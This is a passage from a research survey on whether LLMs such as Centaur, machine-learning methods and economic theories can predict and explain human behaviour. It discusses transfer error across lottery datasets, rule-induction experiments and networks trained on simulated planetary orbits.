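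The second task used human data and was part of Centaur's training. The experimenter dictates the first four choices between two slot machines, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. People with six free choices try the machine that looks worse more often, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the established model did. When it generated its own choices, it did not try the worse-looking machine more often when it had six, and its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's did.

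This conflicts with what Binz and colleagues reported. On the same task, they found that Centaur and people earned nearly equal scores and explored a similar amount. A model can earn as many points as people without exploring as they do, but the two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile, and someone needs to work out why they differ.

The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number. They aren't told which to use, only whether each card was right, and they have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, sometimes sticking to an old rule and sometimes abandoning a correct one. A model designed for the task was better than Centaur at predicting people and generating behaviour like theirs. For anyone interested in rules, this is the most worrying of these results,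 because the task was new to Centaur and consists of finding a rule and noticing when it no longer applies.

Such failures plausibly occur because small errors compound. In training, the history given to Centaur always came from a person, who would eventually react to losing. When Centaur plays alone, the history consists of its own choices. If it is slightly too likely to repeat them, each repetition makes the next one more likely, and no human choice corrects it.

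The objection that Centaur is an unreliable simulated participant still holds, at least for tasks in which people have to adapt. It also affects what one can conclude from the prediction scores, because somebody who wants to know how people will behave in a game that nobody has played yet has no human choices to give the model.

### Limits that people have and Centaur lacks

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways after absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* gives short-term memory and reaction times as two examples where Centaur differed considerably from people.

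A person who has to repeat a long list of digits forgets some of them, but Centaur has the whole list in its input and can copy it. Some transcripts in Psych-101 record that a participant pressed a key in, say, 753 milliseconds, and Centaur generates a similar number as the next piece of text, which doesn't measure how long it took to respond. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes both points, and adds that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text versions of the experiments. Nobody knows whether people would behave the same way if they read about coloured shapes instead of seeing them.

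Absurd instructions are weak evidence here for the same reason as the order to press J. A longer list of digits is a better test, because it is a change that a psychologist might ordinarily make to a memory experiment. If a model predicts how people do on short lists only because it has seen their results on short lists, it has learned nothing about the limit that causes their errors, and its predictions will fail on longer lists.

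Social behaviour has similar limits. People can keep track of who has repaid favours in a group of five, but probably not in a group of two hundred, and at some point they have to rely on reputation or written records. A model that fits the behaviour of small groups without representing this limit could wrongly predict that large groups work the same way. Nobody in this dispute tested such a case, so the possibility is a reason for caution rather than evidence against Centaur.

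### Whether prediction explains anything

The objections so far concern whether Centaur's predictions will hold, and better data or training might answer them. Some critics also make a conceptual objection, that predicting what people do does not explain why they do it. This objection would stand even if every prediction came true. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times (2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring", because Centaur's developers had not built it from any theory of cognition.

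Orr and colleagues argue that a theory must rule out some kinds of behaviour. They favour theories such as ACT-R and Soar, which are computer programs that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work. No serious theory of this kind allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network like Centaur's could learn either pattern from data that contained it, so its success with human data reveals little about what is distinctive about human behaviour. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", because if its predictions had been no better than chance, it would have been unclear whether the fault lay in the data, the training method, the type of network or any of 70 billion parameters.

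Part of this argument goes too far. The untrained network could fit almost anything, but once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that can be wrong, as they were in the card-sorting test. Orr and colleagues also stress that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101, but the fine-tuning trained only about ten per choice. Memorising some participants' choices also would not by itself predict those of others.

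Centaur's errors are still uninformative. Suppose that, under a theory that people are self-interested but fair, they should each pay 5 dollars into a common pool. If they pay only 2, something is wrong with the theory's account of fairness, and researchers can try to fix it. When Centaur gets the same game wrong, researchers learn only that its prediction failed.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, offer a framework for judging how much a model's performance reveals about cognition. They want to counter what they call the ascription fallacy, which is to assume that a machine that produces the same output as a person does so by the process that psychologists use to explain the person's output. Different processes can produce the same result. For example, an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings as a bird does.

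They support this with an experiment on the two-step task, which was presented earlier through the spaceship and magic carpet stories. Other LLMs, which had not been trained on the task, received a description of its structure along with their input. These models fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If different systems can match people about equally well, we cannot conclude from a good match that any one of them works as people do. The result also weakens the case that Centaur needed its special training to do well on this task, although this is only one of 160 tasks.

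One could reply that such critics are biased towards human ways of doing things. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from a human one. This is a fair reply to anyone who says Centaur cannot really do a task because it does it differently from humans. It doesn't answer the conceptual objection, because a theory of human cognition is about how humans do things.

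Centaur's developers have largely conceded the point. Orr and colleagues note that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the version in *Nature* made a weaker claim. When The New York Times asked Marcel Binz whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he said that "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box", but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. Even Orr and colleagues think it could be useful for prediction in areas such as medicine and disaster response, as long as mistakes would not do too much harm or conditions are stable enough that it doesn't have to extrapolate.

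The conceptual objection matters even to someone who only wants predictions, because an explanation helps one judge where a prediction will stop working. If people give money away because the other person can see them, their generosity should fall when nobody is watching. A model trained only on public giving might predict the same gifts in private, and its past accuracy would not reveal the error.

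## The view that theory has to supply the rules

Supporters of the third view hold that data can test a theory and estimate its parameters, but that the form of the rule has to come from an account of why people act as they do.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes learning a rule from data as searching a set of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average error. If the set contains every possible rule, the data cannot determine which one to choose, just as the 20-dollar offers could not distinguish between the two instructions that fitted them. The researcher therefore has to narrow the set before fitting, and how they narrow it determines the predictions for new cases.

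Machine learning researchers usually choose a large set of candidate rules that a computer can search efficiently, while economists choose a small set they can interpret. Everyone agrees that the set must be restricted somehow, and a preference for short descriptions is also a restriction. They disagree about whether the restriction should come from theory. The argument for theory is that people probably have much the same reasons for acting in a new setting as in an old one, whereas a restriction chosen for ease of computation has no particular connection to people.

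### Relations that survive a change of setting

A researcher can look for such reasons by checking whether a relation stays the same when the setting changes. Suppose that people in two towns give about two dollars more when they have an audience. In the first town, most public sessions take place in the morning and most private ones in the evening, so gifts are larger in the morning. In the second town the timetable is reversed, and gifts are larger in the evening. The time of day predicts gifts within each town, but a prediction based on one town's pattern fails in the other, so the time of day is probably not a cause. The audience is a better candidate because its relation to gifts is *invariant*, meaning that it holds across deliberately different settings. Manning and Horton say this principle inspired them to check their instructions in a second game.

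Invariance is evidence of a cause, but not proof. If both towns had held their public sessions in the morning, the time of day would have passed the test too, and more towns with the same timetable would not have helped. A real cause can also fail the test. An audience might add two dollars in a village and fifty cents in a city, so the relation changes even though the audience matters in both. And a new setting may alter the relation, which is the concern behind the Lucas critique in economics. Manning and Horton accept that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model.

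### Predicting one group's choices from another's

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether theories carry over better than flexible methods, using 44 datasets from 14 papers in experimental economics. One of the papers supplied 30 of the datasets, each from a different country. The 44 datasets range in size from 72 to 8,906 observations. Each observation consists of a lottery with two possible prizes and a participant's *certainty equivalent*, the sum they considered worth exactly as much as the lottery. For example, someone who would be equally happy with $3 for sure or an even chance of $10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $3 for that lottery.

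The researchers compared two theories with two machine-learning methods. In *expected utility theory*, people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The version in this study has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. In the version of prospect theory that the researchers used, people also treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. A lottery that pays *z*₁ with probability *p*, and *z*₂ otherwise, has the value

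*w*(*p*) × *v*(*z*₁) + (1 − *w*(*p*)) × *v*(*z*₂)

Here *v*(*z*) is *z*^α for gains and −(−*z*)^β for losses, and *w*(*p*) is δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ). With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 1 per cent chance counts as nearly 5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 75 per cent. The theory supplies the form of these formulas, and the values of α, β, γ and δ are estimated from the data.

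The machine-learning methods, which the researchers call black boxes, were a random forest and kernel regression. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $8, and predicts a single sum for each group. *Kernel regression* bases its prediction for a lottery mainly on the most similar lotteries in the data.

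When the researchers fitted and tested the methods within a single dataset, each black-box method beat both theories in 38 of the 44 datasets, but the margins were small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each method to one dataset and used it, unchanged, to predict another. The *transfer error* is the average error on the second dataset. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, the researchers also divided it by the smallest error any of the methods achieves when fitted to the second dataset. If prospect theory fitted in one country misses by $3 in another, and the best method fitted in that other country misses by $2, the normalised transfer error is 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that a method fitted elsewhere predicts as well as the best method fitted locally. The researchers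 also report the transfer error divided by the same method's error after refitting, but a rule that always predicts $5 would get a perfect score on that ratio, however inaccurate it was, because refitting would not change its predictions.

### From 44 datasets to the next one

There are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one dataset for fitting and another for testing. To forecast the error on an uncollected 45th dataset, the researchers assume that the datasets are *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody can tell in advance how the new one will differ from the rest. Adding it raises the number of ordered pairs to 45 × 44 = 1,980. If the datasets are exchangeable, the error from fitting on a randomly chosen old dataset and testing on the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,980 errors.

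Of the 1,892 errors that the researchers can compute, 95 per cent are no larger than their 95th percentile. Even if the other 88 were all larger, 91 per cent of the full set (0.95 × 1,892 / 1,980) would still be at or below that value. The new error therefore has at least a 91 per cent chance of being at or below it. The same reasoning applies to the 5th percentile, so the range between the two percentiles, called a *forecast interval*, has at least an 81 per cent chance of containing the new error. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, presents a later version of the study, with a sharper proof that raises this minimum to 86 per cent for the same range.

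The interval for the normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods do equally well in a good case, but in a bad case the random forest's error is more than six times the smallest achievable error, while prospect theory's is less than three times. Because the intervals overlap, the random forest may do better for a particular pair of groups, but Andrews and colleagues found that its error was rarely much smaller than prospect theory's and sometimes much larger.

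Exchangeability can fail, for example when researchers choose promising places to run their experiments. In trials of Opower's energy-saving programme, site characteristics were correlated with the size of the effect. Andrews and colleagues therefore also calculated how high the upper end of each interval could go if the new dataset came from a different source than the old ones. Prospect theory's worst case was no higher than the random forest's, however much they allowed the sources to differ.

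### Why the theories carried over

In the data from 30 countries, where almost everybody had valued the same lotteries, the intervals for transfer error were practically the same for all the methods. If flexible methods transferred worse elsewhere mainly because they had learned the quirks of one group and so predicted the next one badly, they should have done worse here as well.

Wu's version adds a test that regroups the same data so that each dataset holds everybody's answers to one of 24 lotteries. A method fitted to one lottery then has to predict the answers to another. The theories did this far better than the black boxes, but their advantage disappears when only the people are new.

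Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up case. Suppose the only observation is that people value a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory fits this if utility is the prize raised to the power of about 0.58, because half of 10^0.58 is then roughly 3^0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by a dollar. If the lottery instead pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the theory predicts about $10.87, the amount whose utility equals the average 0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

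The real data fit this account. Three of the 44 datasets used one pair of prizes throughout and varied only the probabilities. When the researchers fitted the methods to one of these three, the random forest's error on other datasets averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times when they used one of the other 41.

Prospect theory succeeds even though it can fit many patterns of behaviour. Liang reports a measure of restrictiveness on which 0 means a theory can fit any pattern and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory scores 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, so a good fit to such data is weak evidence for it. Its accuracy on new lotteries is better evidence, because that accuracy depends on how the theory's formulas connect one lottery to another.

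This result may not extend to social rules, for two reasons. All 44 datasets involve the same task, valuing lotteries, which is not social behaviour, so the study covers new people and new numbers but no new rules or kinds of task. The gap also narrowed when the researchers fitted the methods to three datasets at once instead of one. Advocates of varied data would expect this, and the study doesn't show how many datasets would close the gap.

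### Drawing experiments from a defined space

Andrews and colleagues had to use experiments that other people had run, whereas Manning and Horton defined a space of possible games in advance. In each game, players choose a number and receive money depending on the choices. They varied the available numbers, the size and nature of a bonus, how the money is allocated and other features, and combined the options in every possible way to get 883,320 games. They then drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They liken the approach to the integrative experiment designs that Almaatouq and colleagues proposed in 2024.

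Testing one design at a time makes results hard to combine. If one laboratory finds generous offers among strangers dividing 20 dollars, and another finds low offers among acquaintances dividing 5 dollars, nobody can tell whether the stakes or the relationship explains the difference. A researcher who draws designs from all the combinations of stakes and relationship can estimate the effect of each.

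A random sample of this size also gives a fairly precise estimate for the whole space. If one theory predicted better than another in 60 per cent of 1,500 randomly drawn games, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of all 883,320 games would run from about 57.5 to 62.5 per cent. This calculation doesn't assume that either theory is correct or that the games resemble one another.

However, it concerns an average, so a theory could win in most games and still fail in every game with a large bonus. Researchers also have to decide which features to vary. If they don't think to vary whether the players know each other, drawing more games will not reveal that it matters. Defining the space of games therefore requires some idea of what influences people, even though this approach needs little theory to score predictions.

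### Wrong theories and how data can correct them

A theory can be wrong and still be more reliable than a black box, as expected utility was in the lottery study. It can also look right because researchers have tested it only on cases that suit it. The Level-1 model of games, for example, predicts that players choose whatever pays best on average against an opponent who picks at random, and it predicted behaviour in existing laboratory games very well. Liang recounts that in 2019 Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to estimate the model's accuracy from a game's payoffs. They used the algorithm to find new games where the model should fail, then had people play them. The model predicted behaviour in those games badly, although people's choices followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

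In the same work, Fudenberg and Liang looked at games where a machine-learning method predicted people's choices correctly and the Level-1 model did not. People in these games behaved as if they disliked risk, which the model had left out. With risk aversion added, the model matched the machine-learning method and also predicted well in other games. The machine-learning method had shown where the theory was incomplete, and the researchers then identified what was missing.

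In 2021, Peterson and colleagues combined theory with a large dataset of choices between pairs of lotteries. According to Liang, they kept the overall form of expected utility or prospect theory but had a neural network learn the curves inside it, such as how much weight people give to each probability. The prospect theory version was slightly more accurate on new data than the expected utility version, and it was also more accurate than prospect theory with its usual formulas. Before LLMs came into wide use, this was one of the more promising ways to derive theories of choice from large datasets, though researchers still needed an existing theory to decide which curves to learn.

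For most social behaviour, choosing the theory is harder. Economists have formulas for the value of a lottery, but someone predicting how neighbours will share a garden has to choose among accounts based on fairness, reputation, reciprocity and custom, few of which make numerical predictions. Trying several accounts and keeping the one that fits carries the same risk of overfitting as trying several instructions for an LLM.

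### Models that start with background knowledge

A random forest learns only from the lotteries in its training data, which is how a decision tree can value a lottery at $3 even though its worst prize is $10. An LLM has learned from a lot of text about money and gambling, so it would probably not make that mistake. The lottery study therefore doesn't show that theories generalise better than LLMs do.

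Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured an LLM's background knowledge by how much survey data a machine-learning method needs to predict as well as the LLM. They gave LLMs short descriptions of people from a long-running American household survey, such as a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child, and asked for facts like whether the person owns a home. They then trained machine-learning methods on increasingly large samples of the survey. Matching the LLM took about 600 people for homeownership but only about 20 for hourly wages, so its knowledge could replace a modest survey on homeownership but very little data on wages. The comparison covers a single population, so it doesn't show whether such knowledge helps in a new setting.

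*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) comes closer to testing that, using a pretrained model that is not an LLM. Google trained the model, TabFM, on synthetic tables, and Aguiar left its parameters unchanged. Aguiar used data from 1,000 American adults who completed 26 lists of choices on matters such as risk, delayed payment, losses and sharing money with someone else. Each list offers the same two kinds of option on terms that change from row to row, and the answer is the row where a person switches from one to the other. Aguiar grouped the lists into eight areas, hid all of a person's answers in one area, and had TabFM predict them from that person's other answers. Its average error was 17 per cent smaller than that of always predicting the median answer. The gain vanished when Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people, so it came from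 the relationship between each person's answers in different areas.

Aguiar then replaced TabFM's last step with a single rule for all eight areas. The rule turns TabFM's internal state into an ideal switching point and treats a person as preferring the available answer closest to that point.

| Method | Answers predicted to within two rows |
|---|---|
| Median answer | 40.4% |
| Single rule, fitted without any answers from the hidden area | 63.2% |
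| Single rule, fitted to all areas | 65.8% |
| TabFM | 71.0% |

The single rule that works for both gambling and sharing contains very little theory, although it is the sort of rule theorists hope to find. Under this rule, people choose the option closest to their ideal, but everything that determines the ideal comes from TabFM's internal state, which nobody can read as a rule. TabFM also had 100 other people's answers to each hidden list, which a researcher would not have for a truly new situation.

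Theory can also enter a model through its training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data. The network predicted the prices of financial options much better than either the economic model alone or a purely data-driven model, and the method allows for the economic model being partly wrong.

None of these studies applies the same test to an LLM and a theory in settings new to both. Wu proposes using transfer error for this, first checking how well an LLM reproduces known experiments and then measuring how much of that accuracy remains in the setting of interest.

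## Whether models find a rule when the true rule is known

Nobody knows the true rules behind how people share money or trust strangers, so researchers can't check a model's proposed rule against the true one. In an artificial task, the researcher chooses the rule and can check both the model's predictions and the rule it proposes. Some researchers similarly simulate choices using a chosen decision strategy and test whether an automated system recovers it.

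In the standard task, a model sees a few examples that follow a hidden rule, proposes a rule, and applies it to new cases. For example, if the list 3, 8, 5 becomes 8 and the list 2, 9, 4 becomes 9, at least three rules fit both examples.

| List | Keep the largest number | Keep the second number | Keep numbers above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 (example) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 9, 4 (example) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
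| 1, 7, 6 (new case) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 1, 8 (new case) | 8 | 1 | 7, 8 |

If the hidden rule is to keep the largest number, a model that has inferred either of the other rules still gives the right answer for the list 1, 7, 6. Testing the model on 7, 1, 8 would reveal the mistake, and so would comparing its stated rule with the true one.

A model can also state the right rule and then misapply it. He and Chen point out that these errors can lead researchers to discard a correct hypothesis or keep a wrong one. If the model writes its rule as a program, a computer can apply it exactly.

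### Rules about coloured shapes

The experiment by Loo and colleagues, in which GPT-4 sorted coloured shapes better than it described its rules, also tested whether learning some rules helps with others. Of the task's 112 rules, 34 depend only on the object itself, such as "circle or blue". The other 78 can also depend on the objects shown with it, such as "the only blue object" or "the same colour as another object". People and models labelled 25 sets of one to five objects and saw the correct labels after each set.

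GPT-4 did much worse on the 78 rules about relations between objects. When it had to state its rule each time, it labelled 69 per cent of the later objects correctly, compared with 79 per cent for people, and none of its final rules was equivalent to the true one. It tended to list the features of objects that had qualified so far. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and not green)", which matched only 39 per cent of the labels it had already seen. Adding more features would not have helped, because no list of one object's features can express a relation to another object.

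GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was using them. But it wrote each rule just before labelling, so it may have followed the rule only because it had written it. It was more accurate when it didn't have to state a rule, scoring 74 per cent on the relational rules and 99 per cent, up from 93, on the simpler ones.

The researchers then trained a smaller LLM, Google's Gemma 7B, to answer as people do, including their mistakes. For each object, the target was the share of participants who had said yes. On new lists of objects, the trained model accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, a program that searches through logical formulas. A copy trained on the correct answers instead labelled 93 per cent of the later objects correctly but predicted people less well, accounting for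 only 58 per cent of the variation in their answers.

Both copies had seen all 112 rules in training, so the researchers trained another copy on human answers for 92 rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people about as well as the copy trained on all 112.

This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the 20 unseen rules shared their parts with the 92 training rules. The researchers suggest, for example, that training on "circle or blue, but not both" and on its negation may have helped with the unseen rule "circle or not blue, but not both". But the negation and the unseen rule pick out the same objects, namely blue circles and anything that is neither blue nor a circle, so at least one of the 20 rules was equivalent to a rule used in training.

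Two further rules required judging whether an object had the majority or the minority colour, which none of the 112 did. On these rules, the trained model behaved almost exactly like the original Gemma. Even after further training on the minority rule, it accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in people's answers on the majority rule. Two rules are not many, but the contrast is large. If it holds for social behaviour, a model trained on economic games might predict behaviour driven by a new mix of self-interest and fairness, but not by a motive that none of those games brought out.

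### Right answers from wrong rules

In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 hidden rules for transforming lists of numbers. A rule might be to remove duplicates and sort the rest from largest to smallest. The model saw up to ten examples and had to give the output for one new list. People had done the same tasks in an earlier study.

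The researchers compared two methods. In direct generation, GPT-4o wrote a program straight from the examples. In *hypothesis search*, it wrote 64 guesses at the rule in plain English and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of the eight condensed guesses, and made up to three revisions to any program that failed on the examples. The program that fitted the examples best produced the answer for the new list.

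| Who or what answered | New lists correct |
|---|---|
| People | 52% |
| GPT-4o, hypothesis search | 49% |
| GPT-4o, direct generation | 36% |

Writing the rule in words first helped a lot and brought GPT-4o close to the human average. However, 45 per cent of the programs that got the new list right did so with a rule other than the true one, as "keep the second number" does on 1, 7, 6.

In about 16 per cent of all trials, no program fitted all the examples, but one of the best programs still gave the right output for the new list. Such a program cannot be the true rule, because the true rule fits every example. The scoring was also lenient, since a trial counted as a success if any of several equally good programs gave the right output.

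Finding the rule was harder than turning it into a working program. The 64 guesses included a correct one in 46 per cent of trials, but in about a quarter of those trials no correct guess survived when the 64 were condensed to eight. When one did survive, GPT-4o wrote a program that got the new list right 96 per cent of the time. An LLM judged whether each guess matched the true rule, so these figures may be somewhat off, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

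As with the rules for dividing money, one new case eliminates only some of the wrong rules, so researchers learn most from cases where the rival rules make different predictions.

### Explanations that fit but are not the simplest

People often prefer the simplest rule that fits the facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether LLMs do the same, using puzzles with invented words so that the models could not answer from memory. In one puzzle, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy.

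The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. One could instead say separately that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy. Both explanations cover every observation, but only the simpler one predicts that gergits are rainy.

Sun and Saparov measure simplicity by counting the observations each hypothesis helps to explain, averaging the counts, and dividing by the average for the intended answer. "Dalpists are rainy" explains three observations, so it scores 3/3, or 1. In the longer answer, each hypothesis explains one observation, so the answer scores 1/3. When three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three explanations, the measure matched the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time.

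The models scored above 80 per cent on puzzles with one hidden hypothesis and one level of categories, but did much worse on puzzles with several hypotheses and several levels. Puzzles with four levels had on average 47 stated facts, 20 observations and between six and seven hidden hypotheses. On these, models sometimes explained every observation but very rarely gave the intended explanation. Some answers repeated an observation as its own explanation, and others reversed a relation, as in "all mammals are cats".

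OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering, did better. On the easier puzzles they explained the observations almost every time but gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often. This gap widened as the puzzles got larger.

In these puzzles the simplest explanation is correct by design. The simplest explanation of human behaviour may be wrong, because the same behaviour can have different causes, just as rompuses and sarpers could be rainy for different reasons. People in two countries may tip waiters the same amount, out of gratitude in one and because of an instruction on the menu in the other. A preference for simple rules is useful for choosing which rule to test first, but that rule still needs to be tested.

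### Whether stating a rule helps

Hypothesis search worked better than direct generation, but GPT-4 sorted shapes less accurately when it had to state its rule. Results for newer models are also mixed. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a few solved examples. In one, the model answered a new question with the examples in view. In the other, it first wrote a general strategy from the examples, without seeing the question, then used that strategy to answer.

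Writing a strategy first lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 74 to 62 per cent and Gemini-3-flash's from 84 to 79 on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. The researchers had kept these kinds of task out of their own training data. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, writing a strategy first raised GPT-5's accuracy from 86 to 98 per cent. Accuracy may have fallen on the BIG-Bench tasks because a short strategy leaves out details that the examples contain. In hypothesis search, by contrast, running each program on the examples could show that its rule was wrong.

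Training can make models better at writing rules. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, by rewarding strategies that led a fixed copy of the model to correct answers. Accuracy on the unfamiliar BIG-Bench tasks rose from 53 per cent for the untrained model with the examples in view to 63 per cent after training. The model's rules also came to depend less on any single example. Removing one of three examples shifted the meaning of the resulting rule by 0.325 on the researchers' scale before training and by 0.087 afterwards.

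Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained models with eight billion parameters on worked solutions to number sequences, which require finding the pattern and giving the next number. The training also improved their performance on realistic problems such as detective puzzles, though training on logical deduction helped slightly more. Most of those problems involve drawing a conclusion from given facts, so the models improved at reasoning in general but did not necessarily get better at finding rules.

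None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The results show which mistakes to look for, but those models may make them much less often.

### A network that predicts orbits

In all these tasks, someone asks the model for a rule. According to Sutskever's argument, this should be unnecessary, because a network that predicts well enough will have learned whatever produced the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on planets, whose law of motion is known.

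Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*, one can calculate where the planet goes next.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter network of the type used in LLMs to predict each next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

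To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, they used what they call an *inductive bias probe*, which works as follows.

1. Choose the theory to test for and identify the quantities it depends on. For Newton's mechanics, these are the quantities in the state.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. An answer might be a weighted sum of a planet's position and velocity. The researchers created 100 such tasks with 100 examples each.
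3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task, then have every copy give answers for the same set of new orbits.
4. Compare the answers across copies. If the network had learned to represent orbits by their state, orbits in similar states would get similar answers from copy after copy, and orbits in different states would usually get different ones. A reference model that receives the true state shows how strong this pattern should be.

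A hundred examples don't determine the answers for most other orbits, so a copy's answers for those orbits depend on what the network had already learned, which is what the probe is meant to measure. The network did badly, as its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for the formula that best reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on one of the masses but not on the distance. For the reference model, the same search found Newton's law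 in every sample, so the search method did not cause the failure.

The researchers' experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the law. They trained networks on records of games, and the move each network rated most likely was legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. When they trained one of the networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which is enough to predict a legal next move.

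A network that predicts people's choices likewise needs only the distinctions that affect the choices in its data. If everyone in the data faces a fine for breaking a promise, the network can predict their choices without distinguishing people who keep promises out of loyalty from those who keep them for fear of the fine.

### Why the network missed Newton's law

Good prediction does not guarantee that a network has found the general law, though a network with a different design might have found it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the failure and produced a network that represents Newton's force.

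One cause was the way Vafa and colleagues had written down the orbits. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network a separate symbol for each. The network had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly, which made it hard to work out distances. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

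The other cause was how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100, its internal state contained an almost perfect record of the size, shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse, and a less precise record of the force. Continuing along a known ellipse gives the planet's next position, and this is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When the network could use only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and the force then determines where it goes next.

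The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions because small errors affected it less. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have meant picking the one without Newton's force. An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one sun, but not the planet's path when a second star passes by. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in such new situations, but they did not test this.

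This success would be hard to repeat with human behaviour. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, so theory supplied the restriction, as supporters of the third view say it must. They also knew to look for force in the network's internal state.

Every sun in their data also had the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues the suns had different masses, and a network given only two positions could not work out the sun's mass, which it needs. People differ too, and it usually takes more than two observations to find out how, so a model of people that ignored most of the past would lose this information.

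### Models that state what scattered cases have in common

The orbit network had learned only from positions, so it could not have stated a law in words even if it had found one. An LLM can, and sometimes does so without being shown the cases side by side. Suppose many training examples each give the distance between the same unnamed city and one well-known city. Identifying the unnamed city requires combining the examples.

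Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained LLMs further on scattered evidence of this general kind, in five tasks. Afterwards the models could state the hidden information without writing out any reasoning, and could use it in tasks unlike those they had trained on. Training sometimes worked where putting the same sort of examples in the prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

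Later work extended this from facts to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which LLMs could describe behaviour they had learned in training. Researchers might therefore be able to train an LLM on people's choices and then ask it for the rule.

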